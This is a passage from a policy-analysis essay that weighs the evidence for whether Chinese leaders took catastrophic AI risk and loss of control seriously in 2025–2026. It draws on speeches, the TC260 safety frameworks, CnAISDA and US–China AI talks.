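One such doubt is how much the top leadership cares about the most advanced systems. In June 2025, five months after Davos, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still considered the question open and expected that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to be an early test. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) predicted that the most important decisions would follow a "cold calculus" of self-interest inside each country. It still favoured talks because they could make systems safer and help each side learn about the other's precautions. On that view,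 a speech like Ding's could be both self-interested and useful.

Some Chinese scholars are also wary of official talk about risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. Dong applied this argument to everyone, and saw the contest over definitions as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. A column in Jewish World Review warns that suspicion between China and the United States could become an excuse for reckless acceleration. It argues that each government needs to know enough about what the other fears from AI, and that they should keep talks about these fears separate from their economic contest.

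## What Chinese leaders said and did about AI risk afterwards

After January 2025, Chinese leaders raised AI risk with their own officials and some policies addressed it, as would be expected if Ding's remarks reflected real worry among them. But at home leaders talked mostly about public order and national security, and the measures that dealt with catastrophic AI risk were mostly plans and guidance.

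The Davos speech probably caused little of what followed. The Third Plenum had already called for AI oversight in July 2024, and 17 Chinese companies had endorsed voluntary safety commitments that December, as Concordia AI reported. The technology also changed. In the same month as Ding's speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that Chinese systems could compete with American ones. By May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, AI safety was back on the two governments' agenda. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* linked its return to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had changed expectations of what AI could do. A Chinese leader who warned about loss of control in 2026 may not have been thinking about it in January 2025.

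### What leaders told officials at home

On 25 February 2025, the Chinese government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It put AI safety on the list of risks that officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public safety. Xi treated AI safety as part of national security at the session, which called for "preemptive prevention", according to Concordia AI.

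These messages were addressed to officials, so they are harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners than Ding's remarks in Davos. But the Politburo grouped AI with the same hazards as the Third Plenum had, which suggests that it was carrying out an existing decision. The plan's list also doesn't define an AI emergency, so a provincial official could take it to mean a wave of deepfake fraud.

The Government Work Report, which the premier presents to the legislature each March, did not address AI safety in 2025. It did add references to large models and "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. One of its drafters told a press conference that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety", and the state economic planning agency mentioned AI safety in its own report for the first time. Legislators promised only more research on an AI law. Concordia AI reasonably found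 the work report's omission unsurprising because the legislature's meeting is mainly about the economy, but the omission still shows how the government ranked its priorities. Premier Li left the subject out of his main domestic report even though he had told Davos a year earlier that humans must control machines.

Xi addressed AI directly at another Politburo study session, on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But most of his remarks were about making China self-reliant in chips and software and getting industry to use AI.

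The April session is the best domestic evidence from 2025 because Xi, China's most powerful official, was instructing the rest of the leadership. It is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, because he asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", the older formula, which Sheehan links mainly to national security. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) more hopefully took a recent speech by Xi, probably this one, as a sign that Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risk might be influencing the leadership.

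Later that year, researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority for governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. They accepted that highly capable AI might escape control but gave it this ranking because they thought it unlikely in the near term. The think tank does not speak for the Politburo, but its ranking fits the rest of the domestic record for 2025, in which officials acknowledged the danger and treated it with little urgency.

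In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he named six main risks, including a threat to the political regime's security. According to China Daily's detailed summary, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect Chinese data, and that Chinese users were leaking secrets by typing them into foreign AI products. He also listed foreign restrictions on technology among the problems.

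Chen came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he talked about cyberattacks. He said AI was lowering the skill and money needed to attack computer systems, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. In *China Daily*'s summary, he did not mention AI systems escaping human control. He wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stricter security reviews, and laws covering AI from research to use. These measures could also help against catastrophic risk, but Chen was mainly worried about people using AI against the Chinese state.

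Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. So Chen's list shows the security ministry's concerns, which were narrower than those of other agencies.

### What leaders told foreigners

Chinese leaders described loss of control more plainly to international audiences. Premier Li told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, in June 2026 that the risks of "technological runaway" had become more pronounced and that the consequences could be severe if governance failed to keep pace, according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). Li was describing a danger in the technology itself, whereas the gray rhino in Ding's earlier speech to the Forum was the competition over AI.

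Xi went further the next month in Shanghai, at his first World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). In the translation MIRI quotes, he said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always be under human control. He had given the Politburo a closely matching list of measures in April 2025, but without the explicit reference to loss of control.

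WAIC is China's biggest AI gathering, so Chinese developers and officials also heard the speech. This makes it better evidence of Chinese leaders' views than Ding's answer at Davos, because Xi could have reassured foreigners without telling the Chinese industry that its products might escape control.

Ding's later remarks varied with his audience. In September 2026, he told a forum in Russia that AI must stay under human control. In October, he discussed AI in Beijing with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, whose chairman is Tim Cook and whose members include many foreign executives. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he called AI a key force behind a new technological revolution and said people needed to develop, apply and govern AI. The nearest he came to a warning was a reference to "common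 security". His Davos talk of brakes and gray rhinos was evidently not part of his standard message to business leaders. But Xinhua's report is short and the meeting was partly a courtesy, so this does not show that he had stopped worrying.

Over the two years, Chinese leaders stressed loss of control most when foreigners were present, and political stability and economic growth most when speaking to Chinese officials. If they were sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk, they would more likely have stressed it at least as much to officials as to foreigners. The difference may partly reflect which subjects are useful in diplomacy, since China can't ask other governments to help protect the Party's ideological security.

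### Which measures address catastrophic risk

Among the measures, technical standards came closest to addressing fears of losing control of AI. In January 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft plan covering 24 current and future AI standards. It included new standards on loss of control, on aligning AI systems with human intentions, and on risk assessment. It also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. In March, a committee under the industry ministry followed with plans for standards on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what a model is doing internally, and on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The committee hoped to finish them in two to three years.

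TC260 also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document first published in September 2024. Version 2.0, released a year later, moved from a static list of risks to managing risks throughout a system's life, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). It included a principle on preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment welcomed the new version's warning that openly released models could help criminals build malicious ones, but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying. TC260 had said only that developers should assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from one model to others.

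Version 3.0, from September 2026, covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system upgrades itself. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) attributes this description to Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI. Recursive self-improvement has no obvious connection with censorship or fraud. The officials who included it in a technical document were taking seriously a scenario that many people still regard as speculative.

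| Measure | Date | Bearing on catastrophic AI risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 draft standards plan | January 2025 | Loss of control, alignment, cyberattacks | Plan for later standards |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | "AI safety", not defined | Guides officials |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | A core focus | No power over developers |
| Safety framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Loss of control, criminal misuse of open models | Guidance |
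| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Late 2025 | General clause on AI | Law, but no new duties |
| Safety framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Agents, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Guidance |

China's binding rules on AI have mostly had other purposes. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Beijing has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and that regulators turned from the content AI produces to the actions it takes only in 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reported that the Cyberspace Administration did not hurry to add binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that it kept its influence through the yearly framework updates. The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explained that the clause created no new legal requirements, and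 that a standard on AI emergencies from the same period barely covered risks from the most advanced systems.

CnAISDA, the association that Xue Lan helps lead, has the clearest mandate on catastrophic risk but the least capacity to act on it. A group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). Elmgren, Singer and Guest also found that by October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

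CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would do so, although some of its members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests. An official of the state planning agency has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, and Singer and colleagues thought it probably did so mainly to take part in global discussions. They also traced CnAISDA to years of work by scientists and former officials, including Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, so Ding's speech three weeks before the launch can hardly have inspired it.

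Many Chinese developers have been slow to follow the guidance. Only five of ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the preceding year, according to Concordia AI figures that Jewish World Review cited in 2026. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own tests that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. These results are about companies rather than leaders, but a seriously alarmed government could have required companies to do better.

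### What followed the "gray rhino" warning

When China used the "gray rhino" label for financial risks, it also set up a new committee and cracked down on risky lenders. Ding applied the label to competition between countries, so the closest equivalent would be Chinese action to restrain that competition.

China did take some diplomatic steps. Xi sent another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit as his special representative, a much more senior envoy than the vice minister China sent to Bletchley in 2023. China signed the summit's final statement, though the United States and Britain did not. In July 2025, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and by October 2026 Ding was asking foreign executives to support it. But the organisation is also meant to spread AI to more countries. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that China put growth ahead of safety in its diplomacy as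 well as at home.

In September 2026, as American executives warned that advanced AI might escape human control, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced development, which he called a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He said it would need China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, The News International reported. Ding had warned twenty months earlier that disorderly competition was the danger, and the ministry was now using much the same complaint to turn down a proposal to slow AI development.

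China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI one of the country's main strategies for growth, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. In November 2026, Xi urged the members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, to encourage wide use of AI, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru. All of this is consistent with Ding's comparison, which treated brakes as a reason to drive with confidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese leaders thought the safeguards on AI were failing.

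However, Amodei's proposal was a poor test of whether Beijing would ever accept a slowdown. He wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and supported export controls on advanced chips, so he was asking China to help slow a race that he hoped it would lose. He also spoke for a company, and the US government was not offering to slow down. Trump had just called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax". Even a Chinese leadership that was deeply worried about loss of control might well have refused.

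During Trump's visit in May 2026, the Chinese and US governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, ending a two-year freeze in official talks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When Xi visited Washington in September, they promised another exchange of views in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The incident channel is modest, but it is one of the few measures that address the danger Ding described, because it could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation.

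Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes beyond Xi's agreement with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying.

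The competition continued. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and by late October China had introduced its own AI export controls. It is unclear whether officials held the exchange planned for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The gray rhino label was a poor predictor of what Beijing would do about AI. After Chinese authorities applied it to financial risks, they acted within months and on their own. Action on AI began sixteen months after the warning, depended on American agreement, and left both countries free to race each other in developing the technology.

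### Shallow concern, or concern that other fears outweigh

One explanation for this mixed record is that Chinese leaders don't care much about catastrophic AI risk and talk about it because it is useful. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued before one of the summits that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. His article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls. Supporters of this view point to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

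The other explanation is that the concern is real but Chinese leaders are more afraid of falling behind and don't trust the United States. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't endanger it after spending years narrowing the gap. Some Chinese security experts count slow progress as a safety problem. A month before Davos, a researcher at a think tank close to the security services listed developing more slowly than other countries among the national security risks of AI, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes.

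China would reject Amodei's proposal under either explanation, so the rejection doesn't show which is right. Steps that China could take alone are better evidence, because they don't require trusting Washington. Hiring staff for CnAISDA would have cost little and wouldn't have slowed Chinese developers. The government didn't do so in the association's first eight months, which is hard to blame on the race and suggests that catastrophic risk was a low priority in 2025.

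The record for 2026 fits the second explanation better. Xi named loss of control in front of the Chinese industry, and TC260 put recursive self-improvement into guidance for Chinese developers, which would impress few foreigners. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* also reports that China has paid more attention to AI risk as the technology has advanced, though it concedes that critics may be right about China's motives in talks. Even so, Wang warned in September 2026 that neither the Chinese nor the American government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident. If China required developers to test their most capable models for loss of control before release, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech, although it might slow the developers down.
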